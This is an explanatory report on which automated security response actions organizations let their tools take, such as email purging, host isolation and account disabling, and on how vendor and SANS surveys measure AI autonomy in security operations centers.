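# Which Automated Security Response Actions Organizations Enable: Survey and Vendor Evidence

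## Response actions and the ways an organization can permit them

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. Many of its alerts come from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on the organization's computers, records activity there, flags what looks like an attack and can act on it. Some alerts may be false positives, meaning the software has flagged harmless activity. If the attack looks real, the next step is a response action, which is a change to a system, an account or a message, such as deleting an email or cutting a laptop off the network. Security products can now carry out many of these actions without human involvement, so organizations that buy them must decide which actions to allow, on which machines, and with whose consent. Some organizations hand part of the monitoring and response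 to a managed detection and response (MDR) provider, an outside service that watches a customer's systems and may act on them.

Containment actions stop an attack from spreading. Remediation actions remove what the attacker left and restore normal service. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the incident guide from the US standards agency NIST, splits remediation into eradication and recovery. The line between containment and remediation is not sharp. NIST places disabling breached accounts under eradication, whereas the automation vendor Tines, in the sponsored Cybersecurity Dive article *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn't* (2026), gives it as an example of containment. Containment seems the better fit, since an intruder can no longer use a blocked account to go further.

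### One incident from alert to recovery

Suppose an accounts clerk and forty colleagues receive the same email, which looks like a supplier's invoice. The clerk opens the attachment, which starts a program on her laptop, and then types her password into a copy of the company's sign-in page. The EDR software flags the program and alerts the SOC.

One early step is an email purge, which removes a delivered malicious message from every mailbox that received it, before more recipients open it. How easily the removal can be reversed depends on the method. Microsoft's *Remediate malicious email delivered in Office 365* lists moving the message to the junk or deleted items folder, soft deletion and hard deletion. Cloudflare's *Retraction guide for Microsoft Office 365* describes an email product in which employees can recover a soft-deleted message themselves, but only an administrator can recover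 a hard-deleted one.

File quarantine moves a suspect file, such as the attachment still on the clerk's laptop, to a place where it cannot run but can be restored later. According to *File Eviction*, an entry in the US nonprofit MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, antivirus software also alters the file so that it will not execute. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) cautions in *Quarantine Suspicious Files* (2025) that quarantine may not stop all malicious activity, because a malicious file that no tool has flagged stays where it is. For example, the clerk's attachment could easily have downloaded a second program before anyone noticed the attachment.

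That program takes its instructions from a server on the internet. The SOC can block the server's network address at the company's firewall, which protects every computer behind it. A wider block covers more of the attacker's addresses but also more innocent ones. Joint government guidance from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) discusses blocking a whole autonomous system number, which identifies one network and all its addresses. Such a block may also shut out legitimate traffic where criminal hosting companies lease space from ordinary providers, and a criminal host can obtain a new number within two to five business days.

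Host isolation goes further and cuts the laptop off from the network except for its link to the security tool. According to Microsoft's *Explain device actions*, the tool keeps monitoring an isolated machine, and on newer versions of Windows the organization can leave email and chat working so the SOC can still reach the clerk. Isolation keeps the attacker from sending commands or moving to other computers, but CISA's *Isolate Endpoints from Network* (2025) notes that the malware's automated steps may still run if they need no live contact with the attacker.

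If an attacker has stolen a password, responders also need to act on the account. Disabling a user account or a service account (one that a program uses) prevents anyone from signing in with it. Session revocation cancels the permission that keeps a user signed in, so she has to sign in again. It is a weak measure on its own because a thief who knows the password can sign in again too. Microsoft therefore advises administrators to disable the account, revoke its sessions and disable the user's devices.

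Even then, the thief may not lose access at once. Microsoft's sign-in service issues an access token, which opens the mailbox and lasts an hour by default. It also issues a refresh token, which an application uses to obtain new access tokens. Administrators can revoke the refresh token, but CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) warns that the access token remains valid until it expires. If the thief's access token was issued at 9:40 and the SOC disables the account at 9:45, the thief may be able to read mail until 10:40. Applications that support continuous access evaluation can end this access in near real time. Other applications issue their own session cookies, which Microsoft's service cannot directly revoke.

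Recovery takes longer. Technicians clean or rebuild the laptop, the clerk gets a new password, and the SOC re-enables her account, reconnects the laptop and watches it for signs that the attacker has come back. The order of the earlier steps can vary. A team that can see an intruder typing commands on the laptop would probably isolate it first and purge the email afterwards.

### What each action changes, and what a mistake costs

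All of this looks different if the invoice was genuine.

| Action | What it changes | How to undo it | Who suffers if the alert was a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email purge | Takes the message out of every mailbox that received it | Move the message back; after a hard delete, only an administrator can do this | Every recipient of a genuine message, who may not know it ever came |
| File quarantine | Moves the file and stops it from running | Release the file | Anyone who needs the file, or a program that depends on it |
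| Blocking a network address | Stops traffic between the company and that address | Remove the block | Everyone who uses a legitimate service at that address |
| Host isolation | Cuts the computer off from everything except the security tool | Release the computer | The computer's user; for a server, everyone who relies on it |
| Session revocation | Cancels the permission that keeps a user signed in | Nothing to reverse: the user signs in again | The user, usually briefly |
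| Account disabling | Blocks new sign-ins | Enable the account again | The person locked out; for a service account, every process that uses it |

Most of these actions can in principle be reversed, but some only under certain conditions. Microsoft can restore a purged message only while the mail system still holds the data, which depends on how long the organization retains deleted mail. Trend Micro's product disables and restores accounts through its own account in the customer's user directory. Trend Micro warns that if an automated action disables that account, the customer cannot restore the disabled accounts, and it recommends manual approval for disabling accounts.

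Reversing an action also doesn't undo the disruption it caused while it was in effect. If a clerk's laptop is isolated for an hour, the clerk loses an hour of work, but isolating a server that takes customers' orders for an hour may do much more harm. The same action can carry very different risks on different machines, which is the main reason permission tends to be more complicated than a single on/off switch.

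### Levels of permission

For any one action, an organization can choose among roughly five levels.

- Off: the tool may raise an alert, but it neither proposes nor carries out the action.
- Recommend only: the tool suggests the action, and an analyst who agrees has to carry it out herself.
- Human approval: the tool proposes the action and runs it only after a person has confirmed it.
- Act and notify: the tool carries out the action immediately and sends the SOC a notice.
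- Act silently: the tool carries out the action and leaves a log entry for anyone who cares to look.

An autonomous action is one that a tool carries out without a person confirming it first, whether or not it notifies anyone afterward. It depends on pre-authorization, which is permission given in advance for a tool or provider to take stated actions without asking each time. NIST suggests that organizations consider letting internet and cloud providers act automatically against certain incidents, such as large floods of hostile traffic, and says contracts should define what a provider may do on the customer's behalf. Expel, an MDR provider, can automatically remove malicious email from a customer's mailboxes, but someone with administrator rights has to turn this on.

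NIST cautiously favors autonomous action. In its guide, a "recommendation" is something an organization should do, and a "consideration" is something it should think about doing. NIST lists automatic containment, such as quarantining malware or moving a compromised computer to an isolated network, as a consideration. It recommends letting staff select containment actions by hand, either instead of the automated ones or in addition to them.

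Vendors' own labels do not match the five levels exactly. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes "full automation", under which the software acts on whatever it has found to be malicious, and "semi-automation", under which some actions run and others wait for approval. The "no automated response" setting turns off automated investigation, but Microsoft's *Configure automated investigation and remediation capabilities* explains that other protective features may still be in effect. The semi-automation label is the easiest to misread, because an administrator might expect a person to confirm every containment action. Microsoft states that this level allows attack disruption, its feature for containing an attack in progress, to act without manual approval.

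### Conditions on permission

An organization can attach conditions to each level, and the most common is probably the kind of machine. Microsoft has customers set the automation level separately for each group of devices, so a company could allow full automation on office laptops and require approval on servers. Trend Micro recommends excluding critical machines from certain response actions, so the organization has to know which machines are critical. CISA advises responders to find out what a computer is for, and whose it is, before they isolate it. An automated tool can't ask around, so it relies on what the organization has already recorded.

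Permission can also depend on the tool's confidence in its verdict. Microsoft says its automatic isolation runs only after a high-confidence verdict, with a threshold it maintains at 99% precision. Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are correct, so by that figure about one isolation in a hundred would isolate a healthy machine. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the software misses. Cloudflare's email product applies the same idea more crudely, letting the customer choose for each category of verdict whether to leave a message alone, move it to junk or delete it.

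Even a high confidence score doesn't make a response safe to automate, though. The Tines article in Cybersecurity Dive gives a hypothetical example in which an AI agent recommends disabling a service account because of suspicious activity, but the account supports payment processing. The agent may be right about the intruder, and the company may still lose sales as soon as the account is disabled. A confidence score estimates whether an attack is happening and doesn't measure the harm the response would do. Tines sells automation software and has an interest in how companies handle this problem, but the distinction holds regardless.

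Permission can also depend on the time of day. A company might require approval during office hours, when an analyst can answer within minutes, and allow autonomous isolation at three in the morning. Any approval rule also needs to specify what happens if the approver does not answer. The tool can wait, ask someone else, or go ahead after a set delay. The last option is effectively autonomous action with a delay, and Tines argues that a workflow should not treat silence as approval by accident.

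Organizations can also limit how long an action lasts. NIST lists duration among the factors to consider when choosing a containment measure. Microsoft's automatic isolation ends on its own after a set time, and staff can release the computer sooner.

### What "enabled" can mean

A company that reports having enabled automatic host isolation might mean that its product offers the action, that an administrator has switched it on, that it is on for some machines but not others, or that the software has actually isolated a computer. For example, a company with 1,000 computers might have a license that covers them all, switch automatic isolation on for 600 laptops but not for its servers, and see the action run three times in a year. "Enabled" fairly describes the license, the setting, the laptop coverage and the three isolations, but each gives a very different impression of how much the company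 lets software do.

Microsoft offers automatic email purging, but its documentation explains that the customer has to choose in the settings which types of message cluster (groups of similar messages) the software may remove without approval. The settings therefore show what a customer has permitted. The action history shows whether the software has removed anything, because it marks such removals as decided by automation.

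The opt-in rate is the share of eligible customers who have turned on a given automated action. It doesn't measure how widely they allow the action, so a customer that allows isolation on a dozen test machines counts the same as one that allows it everywhere. Products also ship with different defaults, so an action may be on at a company where nobody chose it. A count of actions that have run is also ambiguous, because a low count may mean that the company restricts the tool heavily or only that it had few incidents that year.

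### Fixed playbooks and actions chosen by an AI model

A playbook is a written or programmed sequence of steps for handling one type of incident. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software runs playbooks across several security tools, so an alert from one can lead to a disabled account in another. ManageEngine's *Cisco Duo* documentation describes a playbook that disables the user if it detects malicious network addresses along with related findings from an investigation. If the evidence is suspicious but unconfirmed, the playbook sends a notice for manual review and stops. If it finds nothing malicious, it ends. Palo Alto Networks' *Containment Plan* includes a playbook for disabling accounts, with a setting for whether the user needs verification first.

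With a fixed playbook, people decide in advance which evidence leads to which action. An AI model may instead weigh the evidence in a particular case and select the action itself. Microsoft contrasts its attack disruption with static playbooks, which it says respond to individual alerts and need constant manual tuning. In the vendor's own account of one incident, the software connected two alerts, found malicious code running on a single computer with no sign of movement to others, and chose isolation as the action most likely to contain the attack. It then started a ready-made isolation playbook, so the AI chose the action but the steps for carrying it out were fixed. An analyst could have triggered the same action by hand.

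An organization that approves a fixed playbook can read the rules and work out beforehand when an account will be disabled, although the evidence that feeds those rules may still be wrong. If an AI model chooses the action, the organization can restrict the possible actions, the machines affected and the confidence required, but it can't know in advance which action will follow from a given alert. All five levels of permission apply in both cases. An AI model may only recommend actions, as in the payment example, and a playbook written years ago may disable accounts without anyone's approval.

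## Surveys that ask about named actions

Many surveys cover security automation, but few ask about individual response actions. Most ask about AI or automation in general, or about a whole area of work such as incident response. The main exceptions are two vendor surveys from 2026, a 2024 survey by the SANS Institute (a US organization that trains security staff), and a 2019 SANS survey, which has the longest list of actions. Their categories differ, so comparing figures across these surveys is often a mistake.

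### AI for containment

The newest figures come from a Tines survey of 70 security leaders and practitioners, published in Cybersecurity Dive in November 2026. About 45 of them (64%) said they use AI to detect threats or spot anomalies, and about 18 (26%) said they use it for containment.

Tines gives isolating a host and disabling an account as its examples of containment, so a single answer covers two actions with very different risks. A company that allows one and forbids the other cannot show this in its answer. All 18 people might work at companies that let software isolate laptops but never disable accounts. The reverse is also possible, though it seems less likely.

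"Use" is also ambiguous here. At some of these companies the AI may isolate the machine by itself, while at others it may only recommend that an analyst do so. Only 9% of the respondents, about six people, described their AI as heavily integrated with autonomy to act on some decisions, so most of the 18 probably still have a person confirm or carry out the action.

On the other hand, Tines asked only about AI. A company whose EDR software isolates machines under a fixed rule, or whose playbook disables accounts, might reasonably say that it doesn't use AI for containment. So 26% is probably higher than the share of respondents that let AI contain attacks on its own, and it may be lower than the share that have any automatic containment.

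The gap between detection and containment is more informative than either figure alone because the same people answered about both. But the figures don't show how much of the gap comes from caution. Some respondents may have a tool that could isolate a computer but have decided not to use that feature, while others may have no such tool.

Torq, which sells automation software for SOCs, published a larger survey the same year. According to Torq's *The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report* (2026), the research firm Sapio Research questioned more than 450 chief information security officers and SOC leaders in four countries. Torq's *2026 AI SOC Leadership Report Highlights* (2026) compares their confidence in AI with their use of it for three tasks:

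| Task | Confident in AI | Using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 97% | 35% |
| Remediation | 95% | 37% |
| Containment | 92% | 37% |

Triage means sorting alerts by urgency and how likely they are to be real, and it changes nothing on anyone's computer. Slightly fewer of these teams use AI for triage than for containment. If fear of disruption were the main thing holding them back, one would expect far more to use it for triage. Confidence does fall in the expected order, but only from 97% to 92%, which is too small a difference to explain much about what people do.

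Torq concludes that teams are willing but that their tools lack a good way to set limits on AI and see how it reaches decisions. Torq sells a product meant to provide this. Still, an obstacle that affects all three tasks equally, such as poor tools or slow purchasing, fits these figures better than a fear specific to containment. The leaders may also have answered from a general impression of how much AI their teams use, which would make the three figures similar regardless of what the analysts were doing.

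The Tines and Torq results are hard to reconcile. AI use drops by more than half between detection and containment in the Tines survey, but is flat between triage and containment in the Torq survey. The results don't directly contradict each other, because detection and triage are different tasks. AI may be common in detecting suspicious activity and much rarer in everything that follows. If so, the big drop comes just after detection, well before containment.

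Respondents may also have interpreted the labels differently. Torq's highlights name containment and remediation but define neither. NIST and Tines disagree about which of the two covers account disabling, so two SOC leaders whose software disables accounts in the same way could have given Torq different answers.

### What "phishing response" covers

SANS Institute's *The State of Automation in Security Operations* (2024) covers all kinds of automation, including AI. Organizations had most often automated phishing response (52%), followed by vulnerability management (43%) and data enrichment (42%). The respondents were mostly security analysts, administrators, architects and managers, and the largest share worked at organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees.

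Two of these three processes, vulnerability management and data enrichment, aren't response actions. Vulnerability management means finding and fixing weaknesses in software, usually before anyone exploits them. Data enrichment adds information to an alert, such as who owns the computer or whether an internet address has a bad reputation. The third process is phishing response, but its 52% figure doesn't necessarily mean that 52% of organizations automatically delete malicious email.

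The fake supplier's invoice shows why that would be a mistake. Suppose one of the clerk's colleagues finds the message odd and reports it. Software might then do the following:

1. Open a case and copy the sender's address, the links and the attachment into it.
2. Check each of these against lists of known threats.
3. Open the attachment on an isolated test machine and record what it does.
4. Search the mail system for other copies of the message.
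5. Delete every copy.
6. Block the sender, and reset the password of anyone who typed it into the fake page.

The first four steps gather information without changing any mailbox, and only the fifth is an email purge. A company could automate those four, have an analyst trigger the fifth, and truthfully say that it has automated phishing response. It might even get most of the benefit that way if most of the messages employees report are harmless, because most of the work would then be checking messages, and few would need to be deleted.

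This suggests that fewer than 52% of organizations purge email automatically, but the true share could also be higher. A respondent whose company lets Microsoft's software purge email without approval might not think of that setting as an automated process, especially if the survey's other questions are about building and maintaining automation.

Other surveys do rank phishing work high. In Palo Alto Networks' *The State of Security Automation* (2022), phishing response was the top priority for automation (37% of respondents), followed by vulnerability management (29%). Respondents were naming priorities, not automation they already had, but the order matches the one SANS found two years later. ThreatQuotient's *The Evolution of Cybersecurity Automation Adoption* (2024) lists incident response, threat hunting and phishing analysis as persistently popular uses of automation.

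ThreatQuotient's term "analysis" seems to describe work that ends before anyone deletes anything. Tines used a similar phrase in *Voice of Security 2026* (2026), a separate and much larger survey of 1,813 security professionals that Sapio Research also carried out. In that survey, 55% said that AI excels at phishing or email analysis. None of the ten tasks in the published list, which range from threat intelligence and detection (61%) to vulnerability management (47%), is a named response action. Respondents were also giving their opinions of what AI does well, which don't show what they have switched on.

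The *2019 SANS Automation & Integration Survey* (Filkins, 2019) asked respondents to write down which key processes they had automated. Some described a process, and Filkins's example is the automated removal of malicious email after delivery. Others mistakenly named an alert that could start a process, or the software that produces such alerts. So it seems that at least one organization was purging email automatically by early 2019, but Filkins gives no count.

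In its 2024 survey, SANS also found that organizations had done best at automating mature, well-understood processes, and that breach response remained a priority for the future. Breach response would normally include containment actions such as isolating machines and disabling accounts. The finding is therefore consistent with most organizations keeping a person involved in those actions, but also with their having automated some of them and not yet the rest.

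### Fourteen actions in 2019

The most detailed list is seven years old and comes from the *SANS 2019 Incident Response (IR) Survey* (Bromiley, 2019), which asked how organizations carry out fourteen named steps in responding to an incident. For each step that applied to them, respondents chose manual, automated or both. The survey calls all of these steps remediation, but they include containment actions such as taking machines off the network.

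The most automated step appears to have been blocking the addresses from which attackers control infected machines, such as the server that sends instructions to the program on the clerk's laptop. About 35% of respondents did this manually, 22% automatically and 39% both ways. In the 2018 survey, 46% did it manually, and Bromiley welcomes the change as a gain in efficiency.

"Both" could describe a company whose firewall blocks well-known addresses automatically while analysts add others by hand, or one whose software prepares every block and waits for an analyst to confirm it. Only the first company allows any blocking without human approval. Address blocking was therefore at least partly automated at about six organizations in ten, but the share that allowed it without human approval could be anywhere from 22% to 62%.

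Manual work became more common for other steps. The share of respondents who manually removed malicious files from infected systems rose from 46% in 2018 to about 52% in 2019, and the share who manually updated their policies and rules after an investigation rose from 52% to about 58%. For ten of the fourteen steps, more than half of the respondents worked entirely by hand. The fully automated share did not exceed 22.5% for any step.

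That ceiling is useful because the list includes two options for host isolation, one for isolating infected machines from the network during remediation and one for quarantining affected hosts. The difference isn't obvious, and a respondent could reasonably have ticked either or both. For each option, no more than 22.5% of respondents had fully automated it.

The list has no options for deleting email from mailboxes, disabling accounts, or quarantining files. The closest option to quarantine is the removal of "rogue files", which is a different action. Antivirus software quarantines files it recognizes, often before anyone in the SOC has looked at them. The files a responder removes by hand are more likely to be ones the software missed. An organization could therefore have fully automatic quarantine and still report that it removes files manually.

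The year-to-year changes deserve less weight than Bromiley gives them. Every percentage in the 2019 chart corresponds to a whole number of people out of 89, so very likely only 89 people answered the question. If so, 22.5% is 20 people, and the six-point rise in manual file removal is about five. *It's Awfully Noisy Out There* (Bromiley, 2018) describes the earlier survey, which had 452 respondents overall, but doesn't give results for each action. The 2018 percentages come from the later report, which doesn't give the number of people they represent. The two groups of respondents may also have differed in ways that affected the results more than any change over the year.

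For the same reason, the 2019 results are not a fair test of whether the 2018 respondents followed through on their plans. About half of those respondents planned to spend money on automating and improving remediation over the following twelve months. A year later, the manual share had fallen for one of the three steps that Bromiley compares and risen for the other two. The plans may have produced little automation, or the people who carried them out may not have answered the 2019 survey.

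### Broader categories since 2019

Later SANS surveys use broader categories, perhaps partly because they belong to a different series, about automation in general. Filkins's 2019 survey in that series asked 218 respondents how far they had automated each of eleven activities. For security monitoring and detection, 27% reported a high level of automation and 8% worked manually. For remediation, 7% reported a high level and 35% worked manually. For incident response, the figures were 11% and 28%.

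This is good evidence that detection was much more automated than remediation in 2019, since the same people rated both on the same scale. The Tines figures from 2026 show a similar gap. But the survey treated "remediation" as a single activity, so a respondent with automatic email deletion and strictly manual host isolation would have had to average the two. Filkins warns that not every organization can safely take the risks of automated remediation, and suggests instead automating the notices and approvals around manual actions.

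Filkins and Bromiley (2021), in *SANS 2021 Automation and Integration Survey*, reduce the question to three areas. The share reporting a high level of automation rose in all of them:

| Area | High automation, 2020 | High automation, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Security operations and alert processing | 24.5% | 35.5% |
| Incident response processing | 10.5% | 28.3% |
| Preventing exposures to the network | 19.7% | 32.9% |

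The share for incident response nearly tripled in a year. Filkins and Bromiley suspect that better detection and response products explain much of the rise, and about a third of respondents said the pandemic had accelerated their plans. Some of the rise could also be due to who answered the survey. Business managers and auditors were among the four most common roles in 2021, and they may know less than analysts about how much work the team still does by hand.

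Even if the whole increase is real, it doesn't show that organizations let software do more to their computers and accounts. "Incident response processing" would cover opening cases, collecting evidence, notifying people and writing reports. A team could automate all of that and report a high level of automation while still requiring an analyst's approval before isolating any computer.

SANS Institute's *SANS 2024 Detection Response Survey* (2024) found that 64% of organizations were integrating automated response mechanisms. That is far above any of the fully automated shares from 2019, but the figures aren't comparable. Each 2019 figure concerns one particular action, while an organization could count toward the 64% by automating any single action on a few machines.

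### Plans, impressions and other substitutes

Several vendors have published surveys since 2025 that come close to asking about named actions. BlinkOps, which sells security automation, surveyed US security professionals about AI agents, meaning AI systems that choose and carry out steps by themselves. Its *2025 State of AI-Driven Security Automation* (2025) reports that 43% planned to use agents to automatically isolate users or devices that behave unusually, and 53% planned to use them to detect and classify threats. *Accelerating Security Outcomes* (Marie, 2025), BlinkOps' own account of the results, gives the number of respondents as 1,000.

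Like Tines, BlinkOps combines isolating a device with isolating a user. Isolating a device has a clear meaning, but isolating a user presumably means disabling the account or ending its sessions, and a respondent might have planned only one of these. The BlinkOps figures also describe plans, in which the gap between detection and isolation is 10 percentage points, compared with 38 points in what the Tines respondents did. The two surveys had different respondents, so the difference may mean little, but it is what one would expect if containment is easier to plan than to switch on.

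Darktrace, another security vendor, asked where AI is having the greatest impact. According to Darktrace's *Chapter 4*, 72% of respondents chose the detection of threats and anomalies, 48% chose automated response and containment, and 37% chose the triage of alerts. Detection again ranks first, and containment ranks above triage, as it narrowly does in Torq's figures. But respondents who chose containment may be judging by what AI does at other companies, or by what vendors say about it, rather than by its use at their own company.

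Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, instead asked how much risk an action could carry before a person had to be involved (Kohgadai, 2026, *State of AI in the SOC 2026*). This may be closer to how security teams think, but each respondent decides what counts as low risk. One company may count isolating an office laptop as low risk, while another may count only adding a note to a case.

Response speed gives an indirect hint about host isolation. SecurityBrief reports on a survey of 700 IT and security decision-makers in seven countries, conducted by the research firm CyberEdge Group for the security vendor Illumio. In the survey, 17% said their organization can isolate a compromised workload in near real time, and 51% said isolation takes hours, days or weeks. A workload is a program or service together with the system it runs on, so it is usually closer to a server than to an employee's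 laptop.

Many of these organizations probably haven't turned on automatic isolation, at least for servers, since far fewer would need hours if most had it on all their systems. The 17% isn't a reliable estimate of how many have turned it on, though, because an attentive analyst can isolate a machine by hand within a minute or two of seeing the alarm, and a company with automatic isolation on its laptops may still be slow with its servers.

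A last group of surveys uses "remediation" in a different sense, to mean repairing weaknesses, for example by installing a missing software update. Mondoo, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities, sponsored a survey of 400 IT and security professionals by Enterprise Strategy Group, now part of the research firm Omdia. Mondoo's *Five Key Takeaways from ESG Report* says that 85% plan to implement automated remediation within 12 to 18 months, with varying human oversight. This figure and Torq's 37% for remediation may not describe the same work, so together they are not good evidence that use is about to double.

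daily.dev's *Are we ready for auto remediation with agentic AI* summarizes an Omdia article that has the same problem. The most common areas for automated remediation in that article are cloud configuration, network access controls, and changes to identities and permissions. The last category could cover urgent responses, such as disabling an account during an attack, as well as routine changes, such as removing administrator rights that an employee no longer needs.

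### The figures for each action

None of the surveys from 2025 and 2026 described above gives separate figures for email purging, file quarantine, host isolation and account disabling. The table lists the best figure for each action. "Not measured" means none of these surveys gives a separate figure for that action.

| Action | Best figure | Survey and year | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email purge | Not measured; the nearest figure is 52% automating a broader process | SANS Institute, 2024 | "Phishing response" |
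| File quarantine | Not measured; the nearest figure is about 52% removing files manually | Bromiley, 2019 | "Remove rogue files" |
| Blocking a network address | About 22% automated, 39% both, 35% manual | Bromiley, 2019 | "Block command and control to malicious IP addresses" |
| Host isolation | At most 22.5% fully automated | Bromiley, 2019 | "Isolate infected machines from the network"; "Quarantine affected hosts" |
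| Session revocation | Not measured | None | None |
| Account disabling | Not measured | None | None |
| Host isolation and account disabling together | 26% using AI | Tines, 2026 | "isolating a host or disabling an account" |

The gap for file quarantine is probably the easiest to explain. Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense (IACD), a US project to promote security automation, pointed out in *Low Regret Automated Response* (2018) that organizations had let antivirus software act automatically for nearly two decades. Many of the same organizations wanted a person to review automated actions that could affect their network. By 2018, then, automatic action against malicious files was so ordinary that researchers surveying new kinds of automation had little reason to ask about it.

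The table gives little support to the common assumption that organizations automate actions on email and files but keep a person in charge of actions on hosts and accounts. The assumption is reasonable, given the harm a mistake with each action could do.

For files, the main support is IACD's observation, which comes from people who knew the field but isn't a count. The 2019 survey doesn't help, because the 22.5% ceiling applies to both removing files and isolating hosts. The surveys also can't show whether organizations are more cautious about accounts than about hosts, because Tines and BlinkOps each combine the two. The usual ranking omits blocking a network address, the action with the clearest record of automation.

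Torq's figures fit the ranking poorly because containment doesn't trail triage, as it should if organizations held back mainly on the riskier actions. The Tines figures fit better, but they compare containment with detection, which isn't a response action. They would therefore look the same even if respondents were as reluctant to let AI delete an email as to let it isolate a computer.

The contrast between 52% for phishing response and 26% for isolating hosts or disabling accounts is weaker evidence for the ranking than it appears, because the two figures measure different things. The first comes from 2024 and covers automation of every kind, which may not include deleting messages. The second comes from 70 people in 2026, covers only AI, and may include companies where the AI only makes suggestions. The ranking may still be right, but testing it would require asking the same organizations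 about all four actions and whether the software waits for approval before each one.

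## Surveys that ask how much autonomy is allowed

Most surveys ask how far an organization has automated its response as a whole, or how much its AI may do alone, rather than which individual actions it has automated. They tend to be larger and more recent than the surveys in the previous section, but their headline figures seem to contradict each other. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Darktrace and the SANS Institute published figures of 66%, 39%, 14%, 13% and 7%, any of which could be mistaken for the share of organizations that let software respond to attacks.

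### Automated response of any kind

SANS asked the broadest question: "Have you integrated automated response mechanisms in your operations?" *SANS 2024 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2024) reports the answers from the survey's first year, and *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) reports those from its second.

| Answer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, fully | 16% | 13% |
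| Yes, partially | 64% | 66% |
| No, not at all | 15% | 15% |
| Unknown or unsure | 5% | 6% |

The question covers fixed rules as well as AI. It also leaves open whether a person must approve each action, so a company whose software prepares every isolation but waits for an analyst to approve it could reasonably answer "partially" or even "fully".

Lemon describes the 66% as organizations with at least some automated response, but that figure excludes those that answered "fully." Including them brings the total to 79%, compared with 80% the year before. (The 64% in the previous section also excludes them.) By this measure, automated response was already common in 2024 and didn't spread further in 2025.

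Full automation seems to have fallen slightly, which Lemon attributes to caution about false positives and harm to the business. The drop may also be chance, because samples of this size would often differ by three points even if nothing had changed. The 2024 survey had almost 400 respondents. Lemon doesn't state the number for 2025, but the 51 respondents from banking and finance made up 17% of the sample, which implies a total of about 300.

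Answers vary more with the size of the organization than with the year of the survey. Among large enterprises, 24% or more answered "fully", while smaller organizations account for much of the 15% with no automated response. Large companies have more alerts and more staff to build and maintain playbooks, so it is believable that they automate more. The exact figure is less believable because Lemon doesn't say how many large enterprises took part. If there were 50, 24% would be 12 people. Someone at a company with tens of thousands of computers may also know how only one part of it works.

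It is also unclear what "fully" means. The 2024 SANS survey asked the same respondents, "How do you currently respond to detected cyber threats?" Only 8% chose fully automated response systems, while 68% chose semi-automated systems and 23% chose manual intervention. The share with "full" automation was therefore either 16% or 8%, depending on the question.

One explanation is that a team may call automated response "fully integrated" once it has connected its EDR software, mail system and user directory to a SOAR platform, even if an analyst still has to approve the platform's actions. There is a similar gap in the manual answers, where 23% said they respond manually but only 15% had no automated mechanisms. Some organizations have apparently installed automation but still do most of the work by hand. Lemon's 2025 report has no matching second question, but only 3% of respondents that year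 said they typically respond within seconds, which also suggests that many in the 13% still have a person involved.

Respondents also described how they automate the path from detection to response, and many use more than one method. Predefined playbooks are the most common (76%), followed by custom scripts (61%), integration with SOAR tools (57%) and machine learning (36%, up from 35% the year before). Most of this automation seems to follow rules that people wrote in advance, which surveys about AI would not capture.

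Even the 76% may include respondents whose analysts work through a written checklist, since a playbook can be a document as well as a program. In the 2024 report, Lemon mentions that playbooks give new staff a structure to follow, which sounds more like the written kind.

These are the latest results as of December 5, 2026. SANS (2026) has not yet released the third edition, which it is scheduled to present on December 9.

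### AI acting with and without approval

Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) comes closest to asking about approval directly. Respondents chose the level of AI autonomy in their security operations center (SOC) at the time. Darktrace also splits the answers by role, including chief information security officer (CISO).

| Level of AI autonomy | Everyone | CISOs | IT managers | Security architects | Threat analysts |
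|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: acts independently, including some remediation | 14% | 18% | 15% | 9% | 9% |
| Medium: acts with human approval | 70% | 75% | 71% | 61% | 58% |
| Low: only recommends | 13% | 5% | 12% | 25% | 27% |
| None: no role in decisions | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Not sure | 1% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4% |

Darktrace's web page prints each role's name below its figures, so readers can easily misattribute the CISOs' answers to the IT managers. The accompanying text gives 18% for executives, which confirms the order in the table.

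Darktrace and its partner AimPoint Group surveyed 1,540 people online in 14 countries in October and November 2025. Most held leadership positions, so the overall 14% is closer to the managers' answers than to the analysts' 9%. The exact weights can't be calculated because the published shares for the roles add up to 112%. Some people may have counted under two roles.

The roles differed most on whether AI only recommends actions. Threat analysts were more than five times as likely as CISOs to say that it does, and half as likely to say that it acts independently. Analysts would have to carry out the recommendations themselves, so they have good reason to notice whether a tool only recommends an action or takes it once approved.

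It also takes little autonomy to be counted in the 14%. "High" includes AI that takes "some remediation actions", so a company would qualify if its AI could only end suspicious sessions on a dozen test accounts. Strictly speaking, a company that lets AI delete emails without approval but requires approval to isolate servers also belongs in the "high" group. But respondents can't choose both "medium" and "high", and a cautious one might choose "medium" because it describes most of what the AI does.

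Prophet Security's survey from August 2026 has finer grades. Of its 250 respondents, 40% were running AI in their SOC. Kohgadai lists how much they let it do:

- 13% limit it to read-only triage.
- 44% let it recommend actions, which a person then carries out.
- 30% let it carry out low-risk actions by itself.
- 13% extend this to medium-risk actions.
- None give it full autonomy without supervision.

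In total, 43% let AI carry out at least some actions alone, about three times Darktrace's 14%. Part of the difference may be that Kohgadai seems to be describing only the teams that run AI, or about 100 of the 250 respondents. As a share of all respondents, the figure would be about 17%, close to Darktrace's.

I would be tempting to stop there, but the match may be an accident.

In Darktrace's survey, 97% of respondents said that AI had some part in their SOC's decisions. If they were AI users in the same sense as the 40% of Prophet's respondents who used AI, the fair comparison is 14% with 43%, and the two surveys' results conflict.

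More likely, the two groups were thinking of different kinds of AI. Darktrace's respondents may have counted any AI in their security products, including the machine learning inside an email filter, while Prophet's may have been thinking of newer AI that investigates alerts. Darktrace also asked specifically about remediation, while Prophet asked about low-risk actions, which could include adding a note to a case.

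The answers about human approval aren't comparable either. Darktrace's "medium" means the tool runs an action once a person has confirmed it. Prophet's list has no such option, so a company that works this way would probably have chosen "recommend", which corresponds to Darktrace's "low". The 70% and the 44% therefore can't show whether human approval became less common between the two surveys.

### AI in use, whatever it does

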